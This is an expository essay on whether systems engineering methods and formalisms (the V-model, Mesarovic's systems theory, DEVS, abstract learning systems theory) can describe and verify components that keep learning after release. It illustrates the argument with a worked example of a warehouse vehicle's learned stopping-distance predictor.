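# Can systems engineering formalisms be extended to systems that learn during operation?

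## What do systems engineering methods assume about a system?

Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, building and checking systems that no specialist could handle alone, such as spacecraft, railway signalling and hospital equipment. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, quotes the US National Research Council's definition of it as an iterative process that turns users' needs into a defined system with an effective design. Engineers write down what the system must do, divide it into parts, build and join the parts, and check the result against what they wrote. A systems engineering formalism is a mathematical language that can describe a system, its requirements and the evidence that it meets them.

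In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning fits this routine fairly well when the trained component is frozen, meaning that engineers fix its behaviour before release. Other components learn in operation and keep changing after release because of the data they encounter in use. Whether the formalisms can cover these components depends on what the methods assume.

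One hypothetical example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that carries pallets and must stop before any obstacle. It continuously predicts its stopping distance and chooses its speed so that this distance fits within the clear floor ahead. Each time it brakes, it records how far it actually travelled and uses those records to update the predictor.

School physics gives the stopping distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration, then

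*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

The vehicle, travelling at 2 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, rolls 0.6 metres before the brakes act and 1.0 metre during braking, a total of 1.6 metres. The designers add a margin of 0.4 metres because the predictor uses only an estimate of *a*. The vehicle may therefore travel at 2 metres per second only when it has at least 2.0 metres of clear floor.

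### The V-model

Engineers draw the standard sequence of work as a V. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of learned components in systems whose failure can be catastrophic, divides the V into three phases: requirements and design down the left side, implementation at the point, and verification and validation up the right. Guideline 2206 from the German engineers' association VDI (2021) divides the work into smaller steps, from requirements elicitation and system architecture through implementation of the system's elements to integration, verification, validation and handover.

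The left-hand stroke starts with needs. The warehouse owner wants pallets to move quickly and nobody to get hurt, but an engineer can't check either wish as stated. A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do, or must never do, under stated conditions. "Stop before any obstacle" is close to a requirement, but it needs more precise conditions, because no brake could prevent a collision if a person stepped out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead. So the engineers would specify a dry, level floor, a maximum load, and a minimum distance at which the obstacle comes into view.

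Then they break the requirement down into requirements on the parts. The sensor must report the clear distance correctly, the brakes must respond within the assumed delay, and the predictor must never underestimate the true stopping distance by more than the 0.4-metre margin. If each part meets its requirement, the true stopping distance is at most the prediction plus 0.4 metres. The speed controller keeps that sum within the clear distance, so the vehicle stops in time.

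Fairley and colleagues list the reviews held during this descent. A system requirements review checks the requirements before detailed design begins, a preliminary design review ends the first round of engineering, and after a critical design review the team releases its designs for building and coding. In the right-hand stroke, engineers test the sensor, the brakes and the predictor separately, join them into subsystems, test those, and continue until they have a complete vehicle and objective evidence that it meets every requirement.

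Systems engineers check a system in two ways: verification shows that it meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that it serves its purpose in its real setting. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the approved requirements, and validation to the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the product. Both can use test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. A pallet-carrying vehicle that stops in time on every trial would pass verification, but it could still fail validation if it drove so slowly that the pallets arrived late.

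All this evidence is useful only if the system that runs is the one the engineers checked. NASA describes a safeguard in which approved specifications, drawings and parts lists establish a configuration baseline for the product. It warns that without a verified baseline and control over it, later modifications can be costly or cause major performance problems. Modifications are normal, but Fairley and colleagues note that changes during production may require new verification or validation, and that engineers must assess every such change before anyone approves it.

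### A system as a relation

Several formal languages exist for this work, and the plainest of them needs little more than sets. Mesarovic (1967), in *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation*, defined a general system as a relation among sets, each of which collects all the forms that one feature of the real thing can take. Sorting the features into inputs and outputs gives

*S* ⊂ *X* × *Y*.

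Here *X* is the set of possible inputs, *Y* is the set of possible outputs, and *X* × *Y* is the set of all input-output pairs. The system *S* is the set of pairs that can actually occur. For the vehicle on a dry floor, *S* includes a brake command at 2 metres per second paired with a stop after 1.6 metres, but not the same command paired with a stop after 0.2 metres.

Mesarovic deliberately kept the definition minimal because he wanted a step between the engineer's block diagram, which is simple but imprecise, and the detailed mathematical model, which he thought unsuitable for working out a system's basic structure. He acknowledged that a theory with so little structure cannot solve many problems on its own, and he left it to later work to show whether it would prove useful.

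One input can pair with several outputs. The same brake command at the same speed produces a longer stop when an hour's work has heated the brakes. The state of a system is what its past contributes to its present output, and given the state, the input determines the output. Mesarovic's chapter in Klir's *Trends in General Systems Theory* (1972) writes this as a function,

*y* = ρ(*z*, *x*),

where *z* is the state, and adds a second function that yields the next state from the current one and the input that arrives in between. Every system whose inputs and outputs unfold over time, he proved, has a description of this form. He also defined a stricter notion, the natural state, which the record of past inputs and outputs settles completely. Brake temperature qualifies if recent braking fixes it. A hairline crack that has never yet affected a stop does not, because two vehicles with identical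 records could differ in it and then stop differently tomorrow.

Two other languages recur in the field. Wayne Wymore's theory of system design, in Klir's volume, defines a system by its states, inputs, transitions and time scale, and adds "coupling recipes" that let an engineer deduce the behaviour of connected systems from that of their components. *Reconsidering the performance of DEVS modeling and simulation environments* (2024) describes the Discrete Event System Specification (DEVS), which represents a system by three sets (inputs, outputs and states) and five functions. The functions determine how long the system stays in a state, what it outputs and which state follows. Mesarovic's definitions also remain in use. Cody and Beling (2021) start from them in *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* to describe learning itself as a relation.

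Requirements and verification fit into the same notation. Let *R* be the set of input–output pairs that the requirement permits. Let *E* be the set of inputs that can arise in the operational domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system has to work. Verification then has to show that

for every *x* in *E*, if (*x*, *y*) is in *S*, then (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.

The test is whether the requirement allows everything the system can do under its intended conditions. Mesarovic's chapter has a similar test, based on a set of undesirable outputs that an acceptable system must never produce. Engineers can't test every pair on a real machine, so they test a selection and cover the rest by analysis.

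### Four working assumptions

A result of this form is useful after release only if *S*, *R* and *E* are still what they were when the engineers established it. They also need some way of working out *S* from the parts. The methods therefore rest on four working assumptions:

1. Behaviour persists after verification.
2. Component properties survive integration.
3. Engineers can write the requirements before they build the system.
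4. Engineers know the operational domain.

Learning in operation puts all of them under strain, but conventional engineering already stretches each one, and the exact form of the assumption matters.

Systems engineering methods assume persistence, meaning that nothing except wear may alter a system's verified behaviour unless somebody proposes the change and an engineer assesses it first. Wear is an exception because engineers know roughly how fast it proceeds and cover it with margins and inspections. *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* (2021) states the assumption more broadly, saying that current approaches rely on a system's behaviour staying the same throughout its lifetime. Taken literally, that is too strong, since brakes wear, software receives patches, and the V-model has a route for modifications. Persistence also allows a system's state to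 change. For example, brake temperature rises and falls all day, but the rule that links temperature, speed and stopping distance stays the same.

Systems engineers assume that a component will behave in the integrated system as it did when tested alone, so integration tests need to look only for what the connections add. They do not assume that a whole is simply the sum of its parts. Klir traces general systems theory to dissatisfaction with the older scientific habit of studying parts in isolation and ignoring how they interact, and the V-model includes tests at each level of integration because combining parts can have unexpected effects. Formal theories support the assumption about components under certain conditions. *EB-DEVS* (2020) notes that DEVS models are closed under coupling, meaning that any set of coupled models is equivalent to some single DEVS model. In Wymore's theory, however,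 an arbitrary coupling of systems may not form a system as he defines it, and an engineer must first find a coupling function that satisfies certain equations.

The assumption about requirements is also somewhat flexible, since Fairley and colleagues expect teams to revisit needs and requirements as they learn more. Still, the requirements review comes before detailed design, and in traditional practice every component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples instead, and that the set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. How much of a problem this is depends on the task. A vision component is very hard to specify because no one can say precisely what arrangement of pixels amounts to a car. The warehouse vehicle's stopping-distance predictor is easier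 to specify. An engineer can write "never understate the stopping distance by more than 0.4 metres" without knowing anything about how the predictor will work, and can check whether a given prediction complied by measuring the actual distance with a tape measure.

According to the National Academies, a safety guarantee has to require that the system stay within its operational domain, and ideally the system would detect that it had left and refuse to operate. Their study contrasts the reasonably predictable surroundings of an industrial robot or a warehouse machine with those of a self-driving car. Even predictable surroundings need to be described, but SureshKumar and Kannan (2026) argue in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model* that engineers often skip this step. Projects move straight from the stakeholders' goals to requirements and architecture, leaving assumptions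 about the surroundings unstated or hidden in the design. A team can easily forget to write down a condition such as "a dry and level floor" because everyone on the team has seen the floor. In what the National Academies call open worlds, a system also meets new kinds of object inside its domain, so an engineer who knows the domain's boundary may still not know everything within it.

### Four kinds of change

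People may call an AI system "changing" or "adaptive" in any of four situations, and the assumptions apply differently in each.

A component can stay fixed while the conditions it operates in change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Learning methods tend to gain accuracy on common cases by making more errors on rare ones, so the error rate rises where cases that were rare in training are common. In the warehouse, suppose that dust halves the vehicle's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, but its software is unchanged and its frozen predictor still uses a value of 2. At 2 metres per second,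 the vehicle now needs 2.6 metres to stop. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, it reaches the obstacle still moving at about 1.1 metres per second.

The orderly response is to retrain and re-release the component periodically. The National Academies describe an "outer loop" for open worlds, in which engineers detect something new, collect training and verification data on it, retrain the component and adjust the rest of the system. The vehicle's maker might gather braking records from the whole fleet every quarter, retrain the predictor, test it and install it in every vehicle. Each version is frozen while it runs, so the engineers can put every release through the right-hand side of the V again. The main objection is the expense.

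When a learned component keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers set by training) in the field, the system changes without a new release. In *Safety Beyond Verification*, Srivastava and Fainekos consider systems designed to keep learning in a particular user's surroundings, from household robots to digital assistants. They argue that assessing the safety of these systems takes more than extrapolating existing verification and validation. Field updates also make copies of a system diverge, so two vehicles that left the factory identical will have different predictors after a month in different aisles.

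A frozen model can also behave differently because its memory, instructions or tools change. An assistant built on a language model may keep all its original parameters but consult notes from earlier sessions, follow instructions that an operator can rewrite, and call outside programs that their owners update. Whether such a change counts as learning in operation depends on its cause. Notes that build up from use count, but a new instruction from the operator is an ordinary modification, which someone could review like any other. Whether the system has changed also depends on where the engineer draws its boundary. If the boundary includes the notes, the system now behaves differently, even though the model itself has not changed. A warehouse example is a frozen predictor that looks up the grip of each aisle in a shared map, which the fleet's software keeps rewriting.

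The vehicle as first described updates its parameters in the field. Its predictor can be as simple as one number, the estimated deceleration, which was 2.0 when the engineers verified the vehicle. Suppose that after every stop the update rule moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the value implied by the new record. A stop from 2 metres per second on a freshly cleaned floor takes 1.4 metres, which implies a deceleration of 2.5. The estimate rises to 2.05, and with 2.0 metres of clear floor the controller now permits 2.02 metres per second, up from 2.00. If the stop had taken 2.6 metres on a dusty floor, the same rule would have lowered the permitted speed to 1.96. No engineer proposes or reviews either change before it takes effect.

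## What breaks when a component learns in operation?

A single stop on a clean floor raised the warehouse vehicle's permitted speed, and no engineer reviewed the change. In *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems*, Shadab, Kulkarni and Salado argue from cases like this that learning produces a kind of system without precedent. Strategies that assume lasting behaviour are ineffective for it, they say, so the field needs new theory as well as new procedures. Their argument fits the vehicle's predictor, but they apply it to AI-enabled systems in general. That is too broad, because an obstacle detector frozen at release follows the same rule in its tenth year as in its first.

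*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a control system that learns during operation. Ordinary control design, the paper notes, assumes a well-defined environment and well-defined ways of achieving the mission. The learning system would probably act differently when a situation recurred, because it might have learned something in between. The paper therefore restricts the design to missions that do not demand strict determinism. Test engineers depend on repeatability, since passing a test is little evidence of how the machine will behave if it might later fail the same test.

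### Open worlds and the outer loop

The National Academies conclude that the V-model has to change for learned components, partly because open worlds keep producing new kinds of object after release. They therefore treat the outer loop of detection, data collection and retraining as a requirement for any system that operates in an open world. Until a retrained version arrives, the system itself has to notice each new kind of object and respond safely.

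The loop starts only if the system detects the novelty, and no detector is perfect. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones, but a network learns to represent only what its training task required. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera software was trained on boxes, trolleys and people that varied in size and colour but were all opaque. A hanging sheet of clear plastic differs from them in transparency, which never varied in the training data. The network may represent the sheet as empty floor, in which case the detector raises no alarm.

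Engineers can hold some known kinds of object back from training and count how many the detector flags as new. The error rate is valid only if those objects resemble the new ones the system will meet, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. The detector that determines whether the system has left its operational domain has the same problem, because its test data must represent conditions outside the domain, which the designers have to guess. Some of the evidence for a safety claim can therefore come only from use, even when the component never changes.

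*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that certification based on a pre-deployment snapshot is poorly suited to systems that change over their lifetime. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, acknowledges that earlier validation may no longer fully describe future behaviour and calls for continuous validation. It also notes a limit to this approach, since a planetary rover moves slowly enough for its team to adjust it over time, but a flyby probe must behave correctly the first time.

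Little research addresses the problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers validate AI agents, reports that validation over time is the least studied dimension in its collection, with 14 primary papers, or 5.3 per cent. It also finds no settled practice for what to monitor, when to validate again, or how to refresh the evidence when an agent's memory or tools change. Worked examples are also scarce. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) compare eleven case studies, from mine-inspection drones to a hospital triage assistant, and machine learning is not central to eight of them.

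### The research roadmaps

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that works for the US Department of Defense, has tried to set out what the discipline still lacks. It published its first framework for AI in 2019, and an article on the roadmap followed in the March 2020 issue of *INCOSE INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering. *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration* (Bank, Herber and Bradley, 2026) reports that the issue became the most downloaded in the magazine's history.

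SERC's *AI4SE 2020 Report* (2020), the record of a workshop that October, describes three waves of progress. In the first, AI systems make decisions that people can follow. In the second, learning systems become robust and predictable enough for critical applications. In the third, systems adapt and learn dynamically from their environments. The roadmap ends in "human-machine co-learning", where people and machines both change their behaviour as they learn from or alongside each other. SERC says that most current systems engineering practice neither envisions nor supports this kind of life cycle.

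The 2021 update, in SERC's *Research Roadmaps 2019-2020* (2019), breaks the ambition into topics. These include "lifecycle adaptation" (how an AI component's performance evolves as the system around it changes), a "continuum" of test and evaluation for systems that learn from changing conditions of use, and formal specification of AI behaviour to support verification. Under "calibrating trust", SERC asks for AI systems that adapt themselves while keeping to rigorous safety, security and policy constraints. The update states each of these goals in a line or two and gives no method for achieving them.

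McDermott (2024), in *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap*, repeats the goal of safe self-adaptation almost word for word under the heading "AI flexibility and resilience". He adds that testing continues until the system is retired. The report on SERC's workshop that September noted the limits of traditional methods for systems that change with operational experience, and suggested that testers move from validating fixed requirements to predicting performance in evolving environments. The goal is probably still unmet, since it remains in the roadmap after three years of revision. The roadmaps are weaker evidence of how hard the goal is to meet, because they reflect the priorities of a defence research body and its sponsors as well as technical judgement.

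SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) summarises two approaches presented at the following year's workshop. Steven Senczyszyn of Michigan Technological University presented a process for qualifying agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. The process systematically disturbs the agent's simulated surroundings and uses statistics to find its operating limits before deployment. Those limits apply to the agent as tested, so if the agent kept learning in the field, someone would have to find them again. Philip DiBona of Lockheed Martin presented a complementary approach, in which monitors track a deployed model's performance and the assumptions about its environment, and report their findings to the team that maintains the model.

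### Which problems come from learning in operation?

Complaints about learned components tend to mix problems caused by learning in operation with problems that have other causes. If the engineers switched off the vehicle's update rule on the day of release, any problem that remained would not come from learning in operation.

Most of these problems remain when a component's learning is frozen. A frozen obstacle detector that misses dark pallets in dim light will go on missing them. Opacity also remains. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs by detecting snow in the background. A neural network that predicts stopping distance could similarly rely on the aisle number instead of the floor surface because aisle 7 happened to be clean during training. It would fail when aisle 7 got dusty, frozen or not. The specification also remains incomplete, because a set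 of training examples leaves gaps whether or not training continues.

All ten challenges that the National Academies list would remain if the component did not learn in operation. The open world, for example, would keep producing new situations that the component could not adapt to. The outer loop they describe ends in a new release that engineers can verify. Their argument for changing the V-model is strong, but it mainly concerns learned components in general and does not settle whether a component can safely change between releases.

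Learning in operation brings three problems: the system's own changes make earlier evidence about it outdated, its requirements change, and its actions shape the data it learns from.

Expiring evidence is the easiest to show with numbers. Before release, the engineers test the vehicle in a dry, level aisle of smooth painted concrete, where it has less grip and decelerates at only 1.5 metres per second squared. The predictor's estimate is 2.0 metres per second squared, so with 2.0 metres of clear floor the controller permits a speed of 2.0 metres per second. The vehicle stops in 1.93 metres, so it passes the test.

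After release it makes ten stops on clean floor, each of which implies a deceleration of 2.5. The update rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way each time, so after *n* stops it is

*a*ₙ = 2.5 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which gives 2.33 for *n* = 10. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, the controller now permits 2.12 metres per second. Back in the painted aisle, the vehicle would need 2.13 metres to stop and would reach the obstacle still moving at about 0.6 metres per second. The predictor has understated the distance by 0.53 metres, which is more than the margin allows. The aisle is exactly as it was on the day of the test, and every record that the vehicle learned from was accurate.

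Evidence about a frozen component can also expire, as it did in the dusty warehouse, but there the environment had to change first. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a shift in the data may invalidate the measurements behind a safety threshold without making the system unsafe at once. After two clean stops, for example, the vehicle would still stop in time in the painted aisle, needing 1.99 of its 2.0 metres, but the 0.4-metre margin would be based on tests of a slower vehicle. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, explicitly addresses how long a conclusion holds and proposes a register of which evidence is still valid. The proposal is untested, and its schedules and thresholds are illustrative defaults.

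Moving requirements are harder to identify, because the vehicle's main requirement, to stop before any obstacle, stays the same. Only the requirements that engineers derived from its old behaviour move. Suppose a warning light must give pedestrians at a crossing 3 seconds' notice. Vehicles approach at 2.0 metres per second, so the engineers place the sensor that triggers the light 6 metres away. If the vehicles speed up to 2.12 metres per second, pedestrians get 2.8 seconds, and the sensor should be almost 6.4 metres from the crossing. The change in the vehicles has made the requirement for the sensor's position wrong, even though the sensor is a separate part that nobody altered.

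*Planetary Exploration 3.0* argues that, for adaptive systems, showing appropriate behaviour in context matters more than checking compliance with predefined requirements. That may suit a probe whose scientific aims change during the mission, but it is poor advice for the pedestrian example, where the 3-second requirement should stay fixed while the engineers work out which derived figures depend on speed.

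The third problem is that the vehicle's behavior partly determines the data it learns from. Suppose the warehouse's route planner prefers aisles where vehicles may go fast. It then sends them down clean aisles, which permit higher speeds. The vehicles record more short stops and raise their estimates, with few records from painted concrete to correct them. The ten clean stops in the example could have come from this routing rather than from bad luck. An ordinary error estimate assumes that the test data came from the same source as future data, but here the system's own behavior affects which data it collects.

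A similar circle appears in digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems. Sensor data update the model, the model's predictions guide decisions about the system, and those decisions affect its later operation. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) treats this two-way loop as the defining feature of a twin. A frozen predictor retrained every quarter on records from the same fleet would have the same bias, but an engineer could notice that the painted aisle was missing from the data before installing the new version.

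### Wear, maintenance, updates and human operators

A sceptic can reply that engineering has always dealt with systems that change. Farrell and colleagues concede that many of the issues they discuss also apply to conventional systems, but think these issues become more pressing when a system makes decisions with little human oversight. The National Academies' account of established safety practice includes monitoring a system for degradation, updating it as needed and documenting every change.

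Learning in operation most closely resembles wear. Brake pads get thinner with every stop without an engineer approving each change, and engineers still consider the original brake tests useful. They know roughly how fast pads wear and in which direction, so they set a minimum thickness and schedule inspections. The vehicle's predictor is similar. It has one learned number, which an engineer can read and convert into a maximum permitted speed.

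The comparison weakens as the learned part grows. Pad thickness falls steadily, whereas a learned estimate can rise or fall, at a rate that depends on the conditions the vehicle encounters. If the learned part is a neural network with millions of parameters, an inspector cannot determine from any single reading how much stopping performance remains. Digital twins help track physical wear, but a twin that updates itself is also a learning component. Chen and colleagues call for continual validation of such models and list adaptation and validation with limited incoming data among the problems that still need research.

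Maintenance, unlike wear, provides a moment for checking. A mechanic who fits new pads can test the brakes before returning the vehicle to service, and signs for the work. The update rule changes the estimate between one stop and the next, while the vehicle is carrying a pallet, so there is no pause in which to check the change.

Software updates seem to answer this, since companies already release them continuously and SERC's roadmap for faster development calls for verification and validation to run in parallel with it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) helps to show what is different. It describes a configuration of an AI system as

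*c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*),

where *k* is the code, *d* the data, *f* the definitions of the features computed from the data, *θ* the model's parameters, *p* any prompts and *e* the computing environment. Behaviour depends on the whole of *c*, and anyone who wants to reproduce past behaviour has to record all six.

A conventional update mostly changes *k*. It has an author and a version number, and every vehicle can receive the same tested copy. The learning vehicle keeps its code but changes *θ* after every stop. A fleet of 50 vehicles that each stop 200 times a day would produce 10,000 configurations daily. These are easy to store, because each differs from the last by one number, but engineers cannot put each one through the tests on the right-hand side of the V. The update process therefore carries over only if they can verify many configurations at once or hold changes back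 until they have checked them.

Human operators are the sceptic's best example. A forklift driver passes a test, then keeps learning for years, becomes faster and may pick up bad habits. Employers accept this without proof of how the driver will behave. They supervise drivers, retrain them after incidents and fit the trucks with speed limiters. An employer could do much the same for a learning vehicle, so the lack of a complete proof is not in itself a reason to reject such a vehicle.

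But a driving test is informative because examiners know a lot about people. Someone who brakes well on clean concrete will slow down on a wet ramp without being tested on one, and can usually explain why. We can't assume the same of a predictor that has learned only from clean concrete. Mistakes can also spread further. One driver's bad habit stays mostly with that driver, but if the warehouse shares learned estimates across its fleet, a value one vehicle learned in a clean aisle can reach the other 49 before the next shift.

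## Can existing systems theory describe a system that learns?

Existing systems theory can describe a system that learns. The simplest way is to use Mesarovic's 1972 state description and count the parameters a component learns as part of the state, alongside physical variables such as brake temperature.

For the warehouse vehicle, let *θ* be the learned estimate of deceleration. The inputs are *c*, the length of clear floor ahead, and *a*, the deceleration that the floor really allows. The controller picks the speed *v* at which the predicted stopping distance plus the margin equals the clear floor:

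0.3*v* + *v*² / 2*θ* + 0.4 = *c*.

The output *y* is the true stopping distance, and each stop also produces the next estimate, *θ*′:

*y* = 0.3*v* + *v*² / 2*a*

*θ*′ = 0.9*θ* + 0.1*a*.

These equations stay the same however long the vehicle works. Only *θ* changes, and it is part of the state, which is allowed to change. The enlarged system is therefore an ordinary dynamical system, in which fixed rules determine the next state from the present state and input. The estimate also qualifies as a natural state in Mesarovic's sense, because anyone can recompute it from the starting value of 2.0 and the braking records.

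Persistence holds again under this description, but the engineers have more to verify. They used to need a result for every input in the operational domain *E*, and now they need one for every input combined with every estimate the vehicle could have reached by the time that input arrives.

In the painted aisle, for example, the floor allows a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, so a vehicle with 2.0 metres of clear floor ahead can stop in time only if it is travelling at 2.04 metres per second or less. The controller stays within that limit as long as its estimate *θ* is no more than about 2.11. Three successive stops on clean floor raise *θ* from 2.0 to 2.05, 2.10 and then 2.14, so the painted aisle becomes unsafe after the third stop.

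That calculation was easy because *θ* is a single number with a simple update rule. A neural network with a million parameters can be described in the same form, but nobody can list the parameter values it might reach. A list of floor types was enough to describe the operational domain of a frozen predictor, but the engineers must now also say which sequences of floors can occur, because the sequence determines the estimate.

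### Abstract learning systems theory

Putting everything into one state hides which part of the system does the learning. Cody and Beling separate it out, in a line of work called abstract learning systems theory. They define a learning system as a relation

*S* ⊂ ×{*A*, *D*, Θ, *H*, *X*, *Y*},

where × stands for all combinations of elements from the listed sets, and

*D* ⊂ *X* × *Y*,  *A*: *D* → Θ,  *H*: Θ × *X* → *Y*.

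The data *D* consist of input-output pairs. The algorithm *A* turns data into parameters from the set Θ, and the hypotheses *H* turn parameters and an input into an output. The system relates data *d* and input *x* to output *y* exactly when, for some *θ* in Θ, (*d*, *θ*) is in *A* and (*θ*, *x*, *y*) is in *H*.

In the vehicle's predictor, *X* contains speeds, *Y* contains stopping distances and *D* contains the braking records. *A* is the update rule, and *H* is the stopping-distance formula with the deceleration left unspecified. The update rule estimates the deceleration from the records, and the formula uses that estimate to predict stopping distances. Cody and Beling call this a cascade of two systems, an inductive system that learns and a functional system that applies the result.

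The vehicle does not quite fit the definition, because the update rule depends on the order of the pairs and a set has no order. If the estimate starts at 2.0, a clean stop followed by a stop on painted concrete leaves it at 1.995, while the reverse order leaves it at 2.005. In *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems*, Cody (2021) notes that the form of *D* is conventional rather than necessary, so an engineer can add a time to each record.

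A fuller definition looks inside the algorithm. It adds a goal relation, which assigns a value to each combination of data and parameters, and a seeking relation, which selects parameters using the data and that value. For the vehicle, the value could be the squared difference between the estimate and the deceleration implied by the latest stop. Cody arranges these definitions into three levels of abstraction:

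| Level | What the description contains | What an engineer can study with it |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Data, inputs and outputs | How hard the learning problem is, and whether the data can control the behaviour |
| Cascade | The same, plus parameters, hypotheses and an unopened algorithm | How varied the learnable behaviours are, and how many examples learning needs |
| Goal-seeking | The same, plus the goal and seeking relations | Whether learning converges, how large its errors are and how much computation it takes |

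Cody points out that the goal and seeking relations cannot be composed to form the algorithm, so the goal-seeking level does not break down into input-output systems. Cody concludes that engineers who build learning systems therefore can't rely on the maxim that if the parts work, the whole will work. This argument concerns the inside of the learning algorithm. The predictor is still an input-output system at the elementary and cascade levels, where engineers can connect it to the brakes, so whether they can design the predictor and the brakes separately remains open.

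### Transfer and online learning

Cody and Beling built their definition to describe transfer learning, in which a target system uses knowledge from a source system. They write that knowledge as *K*ₛ ⊂ *D*ₛ × Θₛ, a selection from the source's data and parameters. The transfer algorithm combines this knowledge with the target's own data to produce new parameters, which the target applies to its inputs. Cody and Beling would call it instance transfer if a warehouse copied one vehicle's braking records to another, and parameter transfer if it copied only the learned estimate.

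They also define negative transfer, which occurs when the target's error is higher with the transferred knowledge than without it. Suppose a new vehicle starts work on painted concrete with an estimate of 2.0. After one stop, its estimate is 1.95, which is 0.45 too high. If it had started from the 2.33 that another vehicle learned in ten clean stops, its estimate after the same stop would be about 2.24, which is 0.74 too high.

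The source and target can differ in structure, meaning the sets of possible inputs and outputs, or in behaviour, meaning the probabilities of those inputs and outputs. One of Cody and Beling's examples is a drone that plans its path using cameras, accelerometers and radar. Moving its software to a drone without radar changes the structure, while moving the drone from desert to jungle changes only the behaviour, because it changes which sensor readings are likely.

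du Preez, Beling and Cody (2024), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning*, apply the same ideas to a system that learns from a stream of data. They observe one system at two successive times, *t* and *t* + 1. It is an online learning system if it tries to update the knowledge it holds at time *t* so as to improve its predictions at time *t* + 1. Online learning then amounts to repeated transfer, with the earlier system as the source and the later one as the target. The word "tries" matters, because an update rule that made the predictions steadily worse would still satisfy the definition.

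Du Preez and colleagues use software that detects fraud in healthcare claims as their running example. A dishonest provider might stop overcharging for one procedure and start billing for several unnecessary extras. The claims look different but are still suspiciously expensive, so the inputs have changed while the link between cost and fraud has not. They call this virtual drift. They call it real drift if the provider switches to prescribing too much medication, because the software then has to check for mismatches between diagnosis and treatment.

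For the warehouse vehicle, the kind of drift depends on what the engineers count as an input. Suppose the route planner starts to choose clean aisles more often. If the braking records include floor type, only the mix of inputs has changed, which is virtual drift. If they include only speed and distance, the same speed now tends to produce a shorter stop, which looks like real drift. Du Preez and colleagues make the general point that a system's behaviour can seem variable under one choice of inputs and nearly constant under another. Recording floor type might therefore help the vehicle more than a better update rule.

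### Models whose structure changes

The system described so far keeps the same parts, but a warehouse also adds and retires vehicles and changes which ones share data. The discrete-event formalism DEVS has extensions for this kind of change. *Abstract Simulators for the DSDE Formalism* (Barros, 1998) adds a component called the network executive, whose state determines which components exist and how they connect.

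Barros's example is a queue of clients with one server. When the queue grows very long, a message moves the executive to another state, whose corresponding structure has two servers. A second message returns it to one. Barros proves that the whole changing network is equivalent to a single basic DEVS model. The proof combines the states of all the components, including the executive, into one large state, part of which determines the network's structure. Learned parameters went into the vehicle's state in the same way. The result also lets engineers nest changing networks inside larger models, and *DEVS Closure Under Coupling, Universality, and Uniqueness* (2025) presents this property as one of the foundations for making separate simulators work together.

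Engineers could manage without an executive by listing every possible configuration in advance and activating one at a time. *An Introduction to Classic DEVS* (2017) explains that this makes models needlessly complex and slow, and that some systems have too many configurations to list. It adds that an executive suits infrequent changes, because each one takes considerable work. An executive is therefore a reasonable way to handle a vehicle joining the fleet, but the predictor's update after every stop is better treated as an ordinary change of state.

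Attia, Foucher and Lavado Villa (2024), in *Benchmarking formalisms for dynamic structure system Modeling and Simulation*, compared the main candidates. Their criteria included which components may change the structure, how fully the formalism describes it, and whether the connection points between components can change. No formalism met all the criteria. They also argue that almost all of these formalisms exclude learning because their rules are predefined. This claim is too strong, because the vehicle learns through a predefined update rule. Predefined rules exclude only changes that nobody provided for, such as a new type of sensor for which no component model exists.

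Another criticism by Attia and colleagues matters more for learning. They point out that a component added during a run may need a different initial state from one present at the start, and that existing approaches ignore this. In Barros's definition, an added component begins in an initial state fixed in advance. A vehicle that joins the fleet after a year would therefore start with an estimate of 2.0, whatever the others had learned, unless the modeller added a step to update it.

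### Learning under variable regimes

Sometimes the standard of success changes too. A warehouse might run its vehicles to save energy one month and to move as many pallets as possible the next. *General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes* (Osmani, 2026) calls each of these setups a regime, which covers the data a learner receives, its task, how it may update itself, how it uses memory and how its performance is evaluated.

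The theory's central idea is a protected core, the part of the evaluation that must survive every change of regime for the learner to still be working on the same problem. For the vehicle, the core could be the requirement to stop before any obstacle. A yes-or-no condition, Γ, determines which changes are admissible. Any change that destroys the protected core is inadmissible.

Osmani accepts that an engineer could put the regime, the memory and the evaluation into a larger state, as with *θ*, but argues that this can lose the difference between a strict limit and a penalty. Suppose the vehicle's score is the number of pallets it moves per hour, minus 10 if it breaks the stopping rule. An update that makes the vehicle break the rule but move 12 more pallets an hour raises the score by 2, so a learner that maximises the score will adopt it. Γ would rule out the update however many more pallets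 the vehicle moved.

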